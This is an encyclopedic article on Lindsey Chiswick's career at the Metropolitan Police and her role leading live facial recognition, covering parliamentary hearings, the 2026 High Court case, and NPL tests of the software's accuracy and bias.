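# Lindsey Chiswick: career at the Metropolitan Police and national role in facial recognition

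## The posts Chiswick has held and what they involve

Lindsey Chiswick is a director at the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, and is responsible for its use of facial recognition, software that measures a face in one image and compares it with faces in others. She is also the facial recognition lead for the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the body through which UK forces coordinate policy. People outside policing know her mainly for live facial recognition (LFR), which uses street cameras to compare passers-by with a list of people the police want to find. She has often explained LFR to MPs, peers, judges and reporters on the Met's behalf.

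### The career record

The earliest firm date in Chiswick's career is September 2018, when she became the Met's Director of Intelligence, according to Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which produced *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). This fits Chiswick's own description of the Met, in *We've got the potential to seriously enhance public safety through technology* (2024), as the place "where I've worked for the last six years". She therefore seems to have joined the force from elsewhere at about the time she took the post. There is no reliable public record of where she worked before that.

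The Metropolitan Police's *Executive Structure* (2019), an organisation chart from December 2019, lists Chiswick as "Covert & Intel lead". She was in Met Operations, the branch under Assistant Commissioner Nick Ephgrave, while Cressida Dick was commissioner. This was probably a working title for the same job, since Clark's dates leave no time for a separate one.

By then she had also taken on live facial recognition (LFR). The best evidence is the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a case about the Met's LFR policy in which Chiswick was a witness for the force. The judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), wrote that she took over responsibility for LFR from a deputy assistant commissioner in November 2019. The Met had used the technology since 2016, at first in trials, and moved to full operational use in January 2020, about two months after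 she took over. She has been responsible for nearly everything the Met has done with LFR since.

Chiswick became the national lead for facial recognition sometime between November 2023 and July 2024. In May 2023 she told MPs that she also worked on facial recognition for the NPCC, but did not say that she led on it. Biometric Update's *UK police plan nationwide rollout of NEC facial recognition on mobile phones* identified Jeremy Vaughan, chief constable of South Wales, as the national lead that November. Its *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* gave Chiswick the title in July 2024, and the NPCC used it on its own website in September.

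In November 2024, Chiswick became the Met's Director of Performance and Insight. The BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, from July 2025, still describes her as director of intelligence. Holgate and Farbey are the better authority on this, because they had her witness statements in front of them and they give a month for the change.

Ben Russell, a deputy assistant commissioner, appears to have succeeded her in intelligence. A page of speaker biographies from Pinner Shul, a synagogue, lists him as Director of Intelligence and, from 2022 to 2024, as commander for intelligence and covert policing. The page doesn't date his promotion, but the end of his previous job in 2024 is consistent with his taking over when Chiswick moved.

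Chiswick kept her responsibility for facial recognition when she changed posts. In May 2026 she was a Met director and the lead for live facial recognition both nationally and at the Met, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The New Statesman (2026) also called her the Met's lead for facial recognition that month.

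Chiswick is almost certainly police staff, meaning a civilian employee rather than a sworn officer with powers of arrest. Nobody has explicitly confirmed this on record, but the 2019 chart gives a rank for every deputy assistant commissioner and commander and none for her. The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Live facial recognition* (2023) lists her as "Ms Lindsey Chiswick" alongside a temporary deputy chief constable whose rank it does give. Her jobs don't settle the matter, since a ranked officer ran live facial recognition before her and another now runs intelligence.

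### Who decides what

News reports tend to conflate Chiswick's posts, which are quite different jobs. The Director of Intelligence has a very broad role. Pinner Shul describes Russell's version of it as covering intelligence work both on the front line and in specialist units. Russell also oversees covert policing and leads the force's work against organised crime. Cambridge EBP's *Simon Rose*, a biography of the detective chief superintendent who ran the Met Intelligence command until February 2022, puts that command at 1,450 officers and staff. So in her first years in charge of LFR, Chiswick had many other responsibilities as well.

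The duties of the Director of Performance and Insight are less clear. The closest description is in the Metropolitan Police's *Commissioner's Report*, which announced an earlier post with a similar name, a deputy assistant commissioner for "Performance, Insight, Tasking and Assurance" to oversee and improve the force's performance. The two may not be the same job. Neither has an obvious connection with cameras, which suggests that the Met gave responsibility for LFR to Chiswick personally rather than to a particular post.

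As the Met's lead for LFR, Chiswick is accountable for the whole programme. The usual public-sector term for this role is "senior responsible owner", though Holgate and Farbey write of "responsibility for LFR". In the High Court case, she explained in successive witness statements how the Met chooses locations and gave the results of software tests. A Technology Board oversees LFR and reports to the Met's Management Board, and the policy is formally the commissioner's, so she does not have the final say within the force.

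The NPCC role involves coordinating forces, which remain free to differ. Mark Travis of South Wales Police told the Lords hearing in December 2023 that an assistant chief constable or someone more senior had to approve each use of LFR there. Chiswick said a superintendent could approve it in London, because the Met required the same rank as it did for directed surveillance. Both forces were working from the same national guidance, the College of Policing's Authorised Professional Practice.

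That superintendent is the authorising officer, who decides whether a deployment (one use of LFR at a given place and time) may go ahead. Other people run it on the day. Under the policy that Holgate and Farbey examined, a gold commander has strategic command and must make sure the deployment keeps to its stated objectives and stays necessary and proportionate. A silver commander has tactical command on the ground and may suspend or end the operation at any point. Bronze commanders take charge of particular parts, including relations with local people. The judges' account of this chain of command does not include the force's LFR lead. If officers stop the wrong person, Chiswick is responsible for the rules and the equipment, while the officers who were there are responsible for the decisions they made.

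### Three uses of facial recognition

Chiswick's brief covers more than street cameras. In 2023 she described three uses of facial recognition to MPs, and the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) lists the same three.

Retrospective facial recognition is the oldest and most common type. An investigator has a picture of an unknown person, such as an image from CCTV, a doorbell or a phone, and a trained operator uses software to compare it with stored custody photographs. The software lists the most similar faces, the operator decides whether any is a match, and the investigator makes further checks. Every force in England and Wales does this through the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology. The Metropolitan Police has since introduced its own system, which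 at first could search only some of its custody images.

In the year to March 2025, facial recognition accounted for 2,126 of the 10,431 people the Met identified from images of unknown suspects, or about a fifth. The founder of the Met's "super recogniser" unit, whose officers have an exceptional memory for faces, obtained these figures under freedom of information law, and the New Statesman published them.

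Officers use operator-initiated facial recognition, which Chiswick called "officer-initiated" in 2023, when they have reason to speak to someone but can't get the person's name. The officer photographs the person with a phone, and an app immediately compares the photograph with a database. The South Wales and Gwent forces were using it at the end of 2025. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that other forces were quietly adopting it. The Metropolitan Police has announced a six-month trial with a small number of trained users.

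In both of these, the police have a face and want a name. With LFR, they are looking for people whose names they already have, so the cameras have to scan everyone who walks by. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, whose figures Holgate and Farbey cite, counted 1,707,194 people scanned in 130 Met deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using LFR, according to POST.

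### A deployment from start to finish

A deployment starts with what Chiswick calls the intelligence case, the reason for going to a particular place. She described to the Lords committee a deployment that the Met had run in Croydon, south London, the previous Thursday. She said Croydon had that year's highest murder rate and the most knife crime. It also had a growing night-time economy, she said, and the violence against women and girls that came with it. A wider police operation was already under way there.

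The Met has tightened this step since then. Under the policy it adopted in September 2024, officers may use LFR in only three situations:

- at a "hotspot" for crime or for missing persons;
- to protect critical infrastructure or a public event where intelligence points to a threat (the Met used it at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow that November);
- where specific intelligence suggests that a person who qualifies for the list is likely to be at a location.

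A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across that is in the top quarter of its local command area, either for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. Chiswick explained to the High Court that analysts find hotspots by laying a fixed grid of hexagons with 200-metre sides over London and scoring each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did and the number of days on which they happened. They then adjust each score for the scores of the neighbouring hexagons, so that a cluster of robberies just over a boundary still counts.

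Staff then compile the watchlist, the set of images against which the system will compare faces. They start from categories of offence rather than named individuals. For Croydon the categories were violence, other serious offences and people with warrants out against them. The current policy also allows people under certain court orders to be included, and who belongs on a list is disputed. The Commission's statistician found that the lists averaged 15,537 entries. When the BBC watched a deployment in Walthamstow, officers said they had put together a list of 16,000 at around five that morning.

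The applicant sends the authorising officer a written form, with assessments of the likely effects on the community, equality and data protection. The authorising officer then considers whether the deployment is likely to achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive could achieve it, and whether it strikes a fair balance between the policing benefit and the rights of everyone who will walk past. If the deployment isn't justified on these grounds, the officer must refuse it.

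The cameras have usually been on a van, with signs nearby to warn people before they come into range. The Met also announces most deployments in advance on its website or social media. It has also begun to use fixed cameras. Computer Weekly reported that, after a six-month pilot in Croydon, the Met planned to put them on lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and to switch them on only when officers are present.

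The software turns each face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every image on the watchlist and produces a similarity score. A score above the threshold triggers an alert. The Met set the threshold at 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024 and has kept it at 0.64 since late July 2024. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist. Chiswick told MPs that the van and its cameras form a closed loop, with no link to London's other CCTV. Police staff whose pictures are on a separate test list walk past about every 40 minutes to check that the system is working.

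An alert puts two pictures side by side on an officer's handset, one from the watchlist and one from the camera. The officer can do nothing if they decide the faces don't match, or go over and talk to the person if they seem to. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, argued before the Lords committee that an alert is not enough to give an officer reasonable suspicion, and that such a stop depends on the person's willingness to cooperate. Similarly, under the 2024 policy, officers should not treat an alert alone as grounds for arrest, search or detention. They should make further enquiries first, unless someone resists and the officer honestly believes that action can't wait.

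The Star reported on two alerts in Victoria in May 2026. Officers questioned the first man briefly and let him go, and police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Half an hour later, they handcuffed a second man and took him into custody in a van. In Croydon in 2023, police made seven arrests in one evening, on grounds ranging from suspected rape and burglary to a missed court date for a road traffic offence.

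If a face produces no alert, the system blurs it on the operators' screens and immediately deletes its biometric data. The Met must delete the watchlist as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours. It normally deletes the camera footage within 31 days. Chiswick told MPs that the Met also keeps matches for up to 31 days, unless the courts need them for longer.

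## How Chiswick became the public voice of police facial recognition

### The Met's programme before 2023

The Met started testing LFR about three years before Chiswick took charge of it. She later told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that the force ran trials with five suppliers in 2016 and 2017 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Staff checked each supplier's ranking in tests by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which compares facial recognition algorithms. They also held their own trials at Hendon, in north London, with police officers from a range of backgrounds. The Met chose NEC, a Japanese company whose software ranked high in the US tests. South Wales Police also chose NEC, from four candidates, after seeking a system to help secure the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff.

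Chiswick told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that the Met had tried LFR once at the Notting Hill Carnival, west London's annual street festival, "in the very early days of us learning to use the technology". The system struggled because the dense crowd put so many faces in view. She said the Met had learned from this to visit sites in advance and look for a better place to put the cameras.

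She joined the Met in about 2018, so she had no part in those first trials as a Met employee, and when she says "we" about 2016 and 2017 she is speaking for the force. When she took over the programme in late 2019, it already had a supplier and several years of trial results. The Met put the technology into everyday use from January 2020. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an advisory body linked to the mayor's policing office, had already set five conditions for using LFR, and she told both committees that the Met follows them.

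The Met still used LFR rarely for the next three years. In its first six deployments of 2022 it scanned about 144,000 people, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police director of intelligence defends facial recognition*. The force then commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the software for accuracy and bias. The NPL finished its report in March 2023, and in May Chiswick told MPs that the Met intended to use LFR more often now that it had the results. By December she was citing 19 deployments, apparently for that year alone.

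### RUSI and the coronation

Chiswick gave a talk on LFR to a specialist audience at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, in the same month that the NPL finished its work. The advertised subject was the "challenges and opportunities" of the technology in UK policing. Liam O'Shea, then a research fellow at RUSI, chaired the talk. RUSI's *Recording* (2023), dated 29 March, runs for 17 minutes and is open only to members.

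The King's coronation in May made LFR much more widely known. The Met sent out three vans with a watchlist of just over 10,000 images, compared with its usual 8,000 or 9,000 at the time. Chiswick told MPs that the main purpose was public safety, because the police had intelligence that some "fixated individuals" would attend and might do harm. She said that once this justified using the cameras, the Met could also list people wanted by the courts or for other offences, if intelligence suggested they would be in the area. The system produced two matches and no false alerts.

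The Met had publicised the cameras well in advance, and Chiswick counted deterrence among the benefits. The publicity also deterred at least one person who posed no threat: Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch and one of the two claimants in the later High Court case. Carlo was active in a republican group that had organised a demonstration at the coronation, and she told the court that she stayed away after the Met's announcement. The two effects are hard to compare because Chiswick gave no figures for deterrence and Carlo could speak only for herself.

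### The Commons hearing

Chiswick appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 24 May 2023, less than three weeks after the coronation. The committee had been examining the governance of artificial intelligence since October 2022, and it used policing as an example of AI already in use. It had called for a moratorium on live facial recognition in July 2019. The policing minister, Chris Philp, was reportedly pressing in private for a national rollout.

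Chiswick shared the first panel with Tony Mansfield, the NPL scientist whose team had tested the Met's software. This helped her, because an outside expert could answer the technical questions about bias. The second panel consisted of Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and Marion Oswald, a legal academic at the Alan Turing Institute and Northumbria University. Both doubted Chiswick's suggestion that fewer oversight bodies would make things clearer.

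Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked the most hostile questions. She said that 81% of the people LFR had flagged were innocent, and Chiswick replied that she did not recognise the figure. Butler then described a person wrongly stopped near Oxford Circus in January 2022, who had to undergo biometric checks even after showing identification. Chiswick did not have the details and offered to send them. Butler asked several times for a demographic breakdown of the watchlists. Chiswick said there wasn't one because the Met chose people by type of crime and deleted each list after use.

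Butler finally asked Chiswick whether it worried her that the Met was institutionally racist, homophobic and misogynistic, as Louise Casey's review had concluded two months earlier. Chiswick called the review's findings "truly shocking" and said the Met had let the public down. She then presented the careful introduction of LFR, including the NPL test, as an example of the reform the force needed. That claim is much more ambitious than saying the software works, and it depends on how officers behave as well as how the algorithm performs.

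Graham Stringer, also Labour, asked whether arrests and convictions had risen against a baseline, but Chiswick could offer only a count of arrests. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative, asked why the police didn't use the cameras to look for every wanted person in London, since an officer with a perfect memory could do so. Chiswick defended the limits on LFR to him shortly after defending its use to another member.

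Computer Weekly reported Chiswick's exchange with Metcalfe, her answers on whether whole CCTV networks could be linked together, and her views on oversight. It did not report Butler's 81% figure or her question about racism, but it included a similar point from Caroline Russell, a Green member of the London Assembly, who said that unequal rates of stop and search and arrest end up built into watchlists. It also reported that the High Court had ruled in 2012 that the police were keeping custody photographs unlawfully, that the problem was still unresolved, and that watchlists draw on those photographs. Nobody had raised this at the hearing.

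### The Lords hearing

The Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee questioned Chiswick on 12 December 2023. The committee had earlier investigated AI in the justice system and wanted to follow up on live facial recognition (LFR) before its membership changed. The chair, Baroness Hamwee, said at the end that the inquiry was "too short for the subject".

This time a critic, the law professor Karen Yeung, sat on the panel with Chiswick. The panel also included Mark Travis of South Wales Police, the other main police user of facial recognition, and Paul Roberts, head of strategy at NEC Software Solutions, which supplied both forces. EU negotiators had agreed a few days earlier to restrict police use of live biometric identification, and Baroness Chakrabarti began her questions with that agreement. She asked what law authorised the British police to be "experimenting" with such technology, and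 Chiswick accepted that no legislation specifically did. Hamwee then invited Chiswick to reject the word "experimenting", but Travis answered instead and said he understood why people used it.

Yeung said she did not doubt the good intentions of the police, but she objected that good results in a laboratory don't show that a system works on the street, where officers still have to turn an alert into a lawful arrest. She also questioned whether eight arrests in 2022 could justify scanning so many people. Chiswick replied that an officer shown pictures of 100 wanted people at a morning briefing could never remember them all, and that the software simply improves the chance of picking one of those faces out of a crowd. Her reply explains how the software supplements an officer's memory, but it largely leaves open whether the arrests justified the scanning.

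Chiswick told Baroness Sanderson, who lives in Brixton, that surveys found broad public support for LFR but that support dropped within particular communities. She admitted that the Met's website was hard to read. When her team met local groups, she said, people often started out negative and knew little about the technology, but by the end of the session "minds change and people become supportive". She also wanted to talk to the London boroughs that had said they didn't want LFR. She gave no figures for how many people changed their minds, but she evidently saw explaining LFR to doubters as a large part of her job.

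### The national role

At the start of the Commons hearing, Chiswick said only that she "also" worked on facial recognition for the NPCC. Later in the hearing, Tracey Crouch asked about an algorithm that Kent Police used to estimate whether a crime could be solved. Chiswick said she couldn't explain it because she was "the national lead for facial recognition" and someone else was responsible for such tools. She used the title again at the Lords hearing. She must therefore have been national lead by May 2023. Her own words to Parliament are better evidence than the press reports that point to a later date.

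The NPCC work consisted of a strategic board and bimonthly working groups, which Chiswick ran jointly with South Wales Police. She told the Lords that there had been "a bit of a gap" at national level and that she and her colleagues had spent about a year bringing the board together. Forces interested in LFR could ask the board how to write impact assessments and how the Met and South Wales had bought and tested their systems.

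Lord Blunkett, a former home secretary, pointed out that advice is not the same as training. Chiswick replied that no other force yet had the technology, and agreed that a national training programme was a good idea. However, South Wales had lent its equipment to Northamptonshire for the Formula 1 weekend at Silverstone, and to Essex for an operation around the night-time economy. South Wales staff travelled with the equipment, and the local force supplied the watchlist at Silverstone. The national lead was therefore coordinating two regular users and a few borrowers, far fewer forces than use LFR now.

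Chiswick could put an issue on the agenda for every force but could not order them to act on it, as an exchange with Lord Filkin showed. He asked whether the two forces had entered LFR in the government's public register of algorithms used by official bodies. Travis said that South Wales met the register's criteria but, after further questions, that it had not registered. Chiswick said the same of the Met. She promised to raise the matter at the national board that Thursday and to have registration written into the College of Policing's guidance.

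### From police readers to the BBC

After the hearings, Chiswick spoke often to people who work in policing. The trade publication Policing Insight published *Lindsey Chiswick*, an interview by James Sweetland that came out of a project on facial recognition around the world, which drew on 34 interviews. Her remark that she was "seeing nothing like" the false alert rate the research had predicted became the headline. Biometric Update covered the interview in July 2024, which brought her argument to the biometrics industry as well.

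In September 2024 the NPCC published an article by Chiswick for Modernising Policing week, a celebration of police technology. She called facial recognition a "game changer" and rejected the label of mass surveillance. Her tone was warmer than in her evidence to Parliament, where she had talked mostly about safeguards. She was writing for colleagues who might adopt LFR, with no critic there to reply. In *Building trust is not just for policing to do*, an interview with the trade outlet Police Oracle that was online by March 2025, she was more guarded about public confidence. As the headline suggests, she wanted others to share the work of winning trust.

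Chiswick reached a general audience in the BBC interview of July 2025, where she said it "would be madness" for the police to let criminals have tools that officers lacked. She had made this argument more mildly to MPs in 2023, when she warned that criminals might use facial recognition to identify undercover officers and said it felt right for the police to "move with the times".

Her case had changed in other ways, though. In 2023 she told Stringer that LFR was not a tool for making large numbers of arrests. Two years later she opened with a total of more than 1,000 arrests. She also had a new argument about money. The Met expected to lose about 1,700 officers and staff by the end of the year, and she said technology could help it use its resources more precisely. Rebecca Vincent, then interim director of Big Brother Watch, called the growth in LFR "an alarming escalation" and said the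 police were writing their own rules. Chiswick answered that the Met was taking "really small, careful steps".

### Who makes the case in 2026

Her next major statements were evidence in the High Court case. In October 2025 the Met filed her second witness statement, which responded to Carlo and to Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London who had analysed where the policy allowed cameras to go. When both of them replied, she wrote a third. In her evidence, Chiswick dismissed the concern that demonstrators in masks might face identity checks. Carlo answered that she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces at deployments, most recently, she believed, at London Bridge in February 2024. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, ruled that Carlo's reply was irrelevant to the legal question and refused to admit it, so they did not decide who was right.

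When the Met won a judicial review over its use of live facial recognition (LFR) in April 2026, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, spoke for the force. He called the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. In June, when the Met announced that it would extend its use of LFR and drones, he said that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", as quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Chiswick had told the BBC something very similar a year earlier. Ministers now argue for facial recognition too. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, has compared its effect on crime to that of DNA matching in the 1980s, as Wilding and Dathan reported.

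Chiswick remained the Met's and the NPCC's lead throughout. The speaker most likely changed because LFR had become a matter of government policy and of the commissioner's own reputation, and so needed more senior advocates.

### Why it was Chiswick

The best-documented reason for her prominence is that she ran the programme. Both parliamentary committees listed her as the Met's Director of Intelligence and left out her national title, so they probably invited her because she ran the programme at the country's largest force. That role probably also explains her evidence in the High Court, where the commissioner was the defendant and needed a witness who knew how the system worked. Her national post better explains the NPCC article, which introduced her as "our Facial Recognition lead". The post probably also helped to bring in the trade interviews.

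The role of the NPL test is less certain. Chiswick told MPs that the Met had requested it, and Mansfield described it as work done "for Lindsey and the Met police". It gave her independent findings to present while critics were still quoting the poor results of earlier trials. She spoke at RUSI in the month the NPL finished, which fits with the Met waiting for the results before arguing its case more openly. But the committees set their own timetables, and the coronation would have raised questions about LFR in any case.

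The Met could have put forward a senior officer in uniform instead of Chiswick, as South Wales did when it sent a deputy chief constable to the Lords. But by the end of 2023 she had answered hours of questions in public and knew the objections well, which made her the easy choice for the next interview. She also seems to have been willing, as she wrote in the NPCC article that she had "always been really interested in new and innovative technology".

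## Chiswick's claims about accuracy, fairness and results

Chiswick makes three main claims for LFR: that it rarely flags the wrong person, that the police can run it without bias, and that it finds wanted people whom officers would miss. The first is well supported. The second fits the NPL's test results, but the Met's own later figures raise doubts about it. The third is plausible, but the Met has not published a comparison that would show how much difference the cameras make.

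### What the NPL test measured

Most of what Chiswick says about accuracy is based on the NPL's test of the NEC software. Mansfield (2023) describes the test in detail in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The NPL recruited 405 people, most of them through agencies that supply acting extras and the rest from the Met's volunteer police cadets. In July and August 2022, they walked past the cameras among the ordinary crowd at four police deployments in central London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after every walk, so the testers knew who had passed and when.

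The NPL later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, far longer than any the Met had used, so that the software would make enough mistakes to study. With the threshold at 0.6, the software recognised listed people on 89% of their walks and wrongly matched unlisted people on 12 walks out of about 4,000, or 0.3%. A longer list gives the software more chances to find a lookalike, so Mansfield divided that rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000. The result was 0.017%, or one false alert for about every 6,000 people. An earlier version had recognised about 72% of listed people and raised a false alert for one person in 1,000.

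The 89% is probably too high. The NPL compared its recruits with photographs only a day or two old, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. It also told them not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. The one in 6,000 is a rough figure because all 12 false matches came from just seven people.

### Chiswick's figures

In May 2023 Chiswick told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Met's six deployments that year had produced four true alerts and no false ones. In December she told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that there had been 26 arrests and two false alerts in 19 deployments. She said the false alert rate was well below the NPL's and called the software "extraordinarily accurate".

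She didn't say how many faces the cameras had scanned, but she was almost certainly right about the rate. At the NPL's rate of one in 6,000, 12,000 faces would produce two false alerts, and the NPL estimated crowds of at least 24,000 on each of its four days in London. Big Brother Watch's table of deployments also supports her claim. It lists three false alerts in 2022, when the Met scanned about 144,000 faces. The NPL's rate would have produced 24.

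The Met's results have since improved. In the year to September 2025 it recorded ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. The higher threshold the Met adopted in July 2024 probably explains much of the improvement, because the NPL found no false matches at a threshold of 0.64.

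Chiswick's figures leave out the wanted people the software misses at that setting. In the NPL test, it recognised only 79% of listed people at 0.64. These misses can't be counted in street deployments, because nobody knows which wanted people were in the crowd. The count of true alerts is also open to some doubt. Big Brother Watch says its observers saw people trigger alerts without officers stopping them, and that the Met sometimes recorded these alerts as true without checking further.

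### Where the 81% came from

Dawn Butler's claim that 81% of the people LFR flagged were innocent comes from the Met's early trials. Fussey and Murray observed the last six, starting in June 2018, for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019). The system produced 46 matches, and the researchers could analyse 42 of them. Officers dismissed 16 of these because the faces didn't look alike. They tried to stop someone in the other 26 cases but lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

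Eight out of 42 is 19%, and the other 81% consists of four people whom nobody identified, 16 whom officers ruled out by eye and 14 confirmed mistakes. Davies (2019), reporting for ABC News, described the 81% as the share of suspects who were innocent, and Butler used it in the same way. That may be roughly accurate for 2018 and 2019, as officers were probably right about most of the 16. But Butler spoke of "a system that is 81% incorrect" in 2023, when the Met was using much better software. Chiswick, who knew that such figures "keep popping up", could have explained all this to Butler.

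In a similar statistic, Big Brother Watch counted 175 matches between 2016 and May 2023, of which 150 (86%) were false. The 2017 Notting Hill Carnival accounted for 95 of the false matches. From January 2022 onwards, the group's table lists three false alerts and 16 that the Met recorded as true.

Even with up-to-date numbers, the Met and its critics would report different false alert rates, because the Met divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned and its critics divide them by the total number of alerts. In a hypothetical deployment that scans 60,000 people, a rate of one in 6,000 would produce 10 false alerts. If the system also raised 30 true alerts, 10 of its 40 alerts would be false. The Met could truthfully report a false alert rate of 0.017%, and its critics could just as truthfully report one of 25%.

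The critics' figure also depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. With five true alerts that day instead of 30, two-thirds of the alerts would have been wrong, even though the software had performed no worse on the rest of the crowd. Something similar happened when the British Transport Police, a separate force, scanned more than 330,000 faces in a trial at London stations. The trial produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By the critics' measure it was wrong 100% of the time, although its false alert rate was about 0.0003%, the same as the Met's.

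The Met's statistic is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the van, but the critics' statistic matters more to an officer looking at an alert on a handset, because it gives the chance that the alert has flagged the wrong person. The Met now does well on both. South East Londoner calculated from the deployment records that the false share of alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is a shaky baseline because it seems to come from a single day at Oxford Circus, with seven false alerts and one true one, but the 2025 figure is still low.

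Of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, officers let four pass, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. But officers can still turn a false alert into a bad stop. South East Londoner reports that officers held Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras misidentified in February 2024, for 30 minutes and asked for his fingerprints after he had shown them several identity documents.

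### Bias and the threshold

Chiswick told the Lords that the NPL test had shown the Met how to operate LFR "in a non-biased way", by which she meant keeping the threshold high enough. Mansfield's results show why the threshold matters. This table gives the number of recruits whom the software wrongly matched at least once against the 178,000 photographs:

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Black people wrongly matched | Asian people wrongly matched | White people wrongly matched |
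|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 22 | 8 | 3 |

(The 89% quoted earlier for 0.60 comes from a second run, in which the NPL let the software accept poorer views of a face.)

Black recruits made 29% of the walks and White recruits 45%, so the imbalance at the bottom of the table is very large. Mansfield found it statistically significant, or unlikely to be due to chance, at settings of 0.56 and 0.58, but not at 0.60 or above. He recommended a setting of at least 0.60. He told MPs he believed the biased settings were outside the range the Met had been using.

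This supports Chiswick, but less firmly than she implied. The NPL counted a system as fair if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and even a real difference is hard to detect when errors affect only six or seven people. Mansfield also used the still photographs to estimate false alert rates for a list like the Met's. At a threshold of 0.60, the rate was about one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,700 for Black women and one in 4,600 for Asian men. For White people of either sex it was below one in 10,000. A high threshold makes errors rare for everyone, but the remaining errors may still affect some groups more than others.

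The same test found smaller differences in how often the software recognised people who were on the list. Black women had the lowest rate, at 83%, against 90% for everyone else. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The software also did worse with people under 21, though most of them had come on the most crowded day, when taller people may have hidden them from the cameras.

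According to the Met's latest figures, reported in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, its LFR system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of whom were Black. All ten alerts came after the Met raised the threshold to 0.64. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. In a statement issued with the figures, Chiswick said the force wanted to show it was using LFR "fairly and without bias".

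Ten is a small number, but whether the result is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If a third were, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts only about once in 300 tries. If half were, this would happen about once in 18 tries. By the usual one-in-20 standard, a simple test supports the Met only if at least about half of those scanned were Black. That is possible in some places where the Met uses the cameras. It would also strengthen a different objection, from a February 2026 report by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) summarises her view that LFR disproportionately affects Black and brown communities.

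The makeup of the watchlist could also contribute. The software can only mistake a passer-by for someone on the list, and lookalikes tend to be of the same sex and ethnicity. A list with many Black men on it will therefore tend to produce more false alerts for Black men, whatever the threshold. Mansfield noted that fairness depends partly on who is on the list, and Chiswick had told MPs that the Met kept no demographic breakdown of its lists.

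She has also argued that LFR might reduce human bias. She told MPs that an officer at Waterloo station trying to remember ten photographs from a briefing will fall back on instinct, and that the software removes some of that. This is a fair point about choosing whom to look at, though officers still decide whom to stop and how to treat them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute raised a more general problem, calling the NPL test "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Chiswick similarly warned the Lords that her results applied to one algorithm from one supplier.

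### The bias in the national database

In December 2025 the Home Office published an NPL test of a different algorithm, made by Cognitec. Police forces use this algorithm for retrospective searches of the Police National Database, not for LFR. They make about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the findings.

The NPL reused the photographs from its earlier study. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of searching for people who were not in the database, when the right answer was to return nobody. At a threshold of 0.8, the software wrongly returned someone in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%, against 0.4% for Black men. These errors disappeared at 0.9, but the software then found the right person in only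 92% of searches where there was someone to find, compared with nearly all of them when it used no threshold. (Each supplier has its own scoring scale, so 0.8 here is not stricter than the Met's 0.64.)

People whose custody photographs come up as possible matches for somebody else are the most exposed to these errors. The Home Office says human checks on every result protect the public. It has also bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

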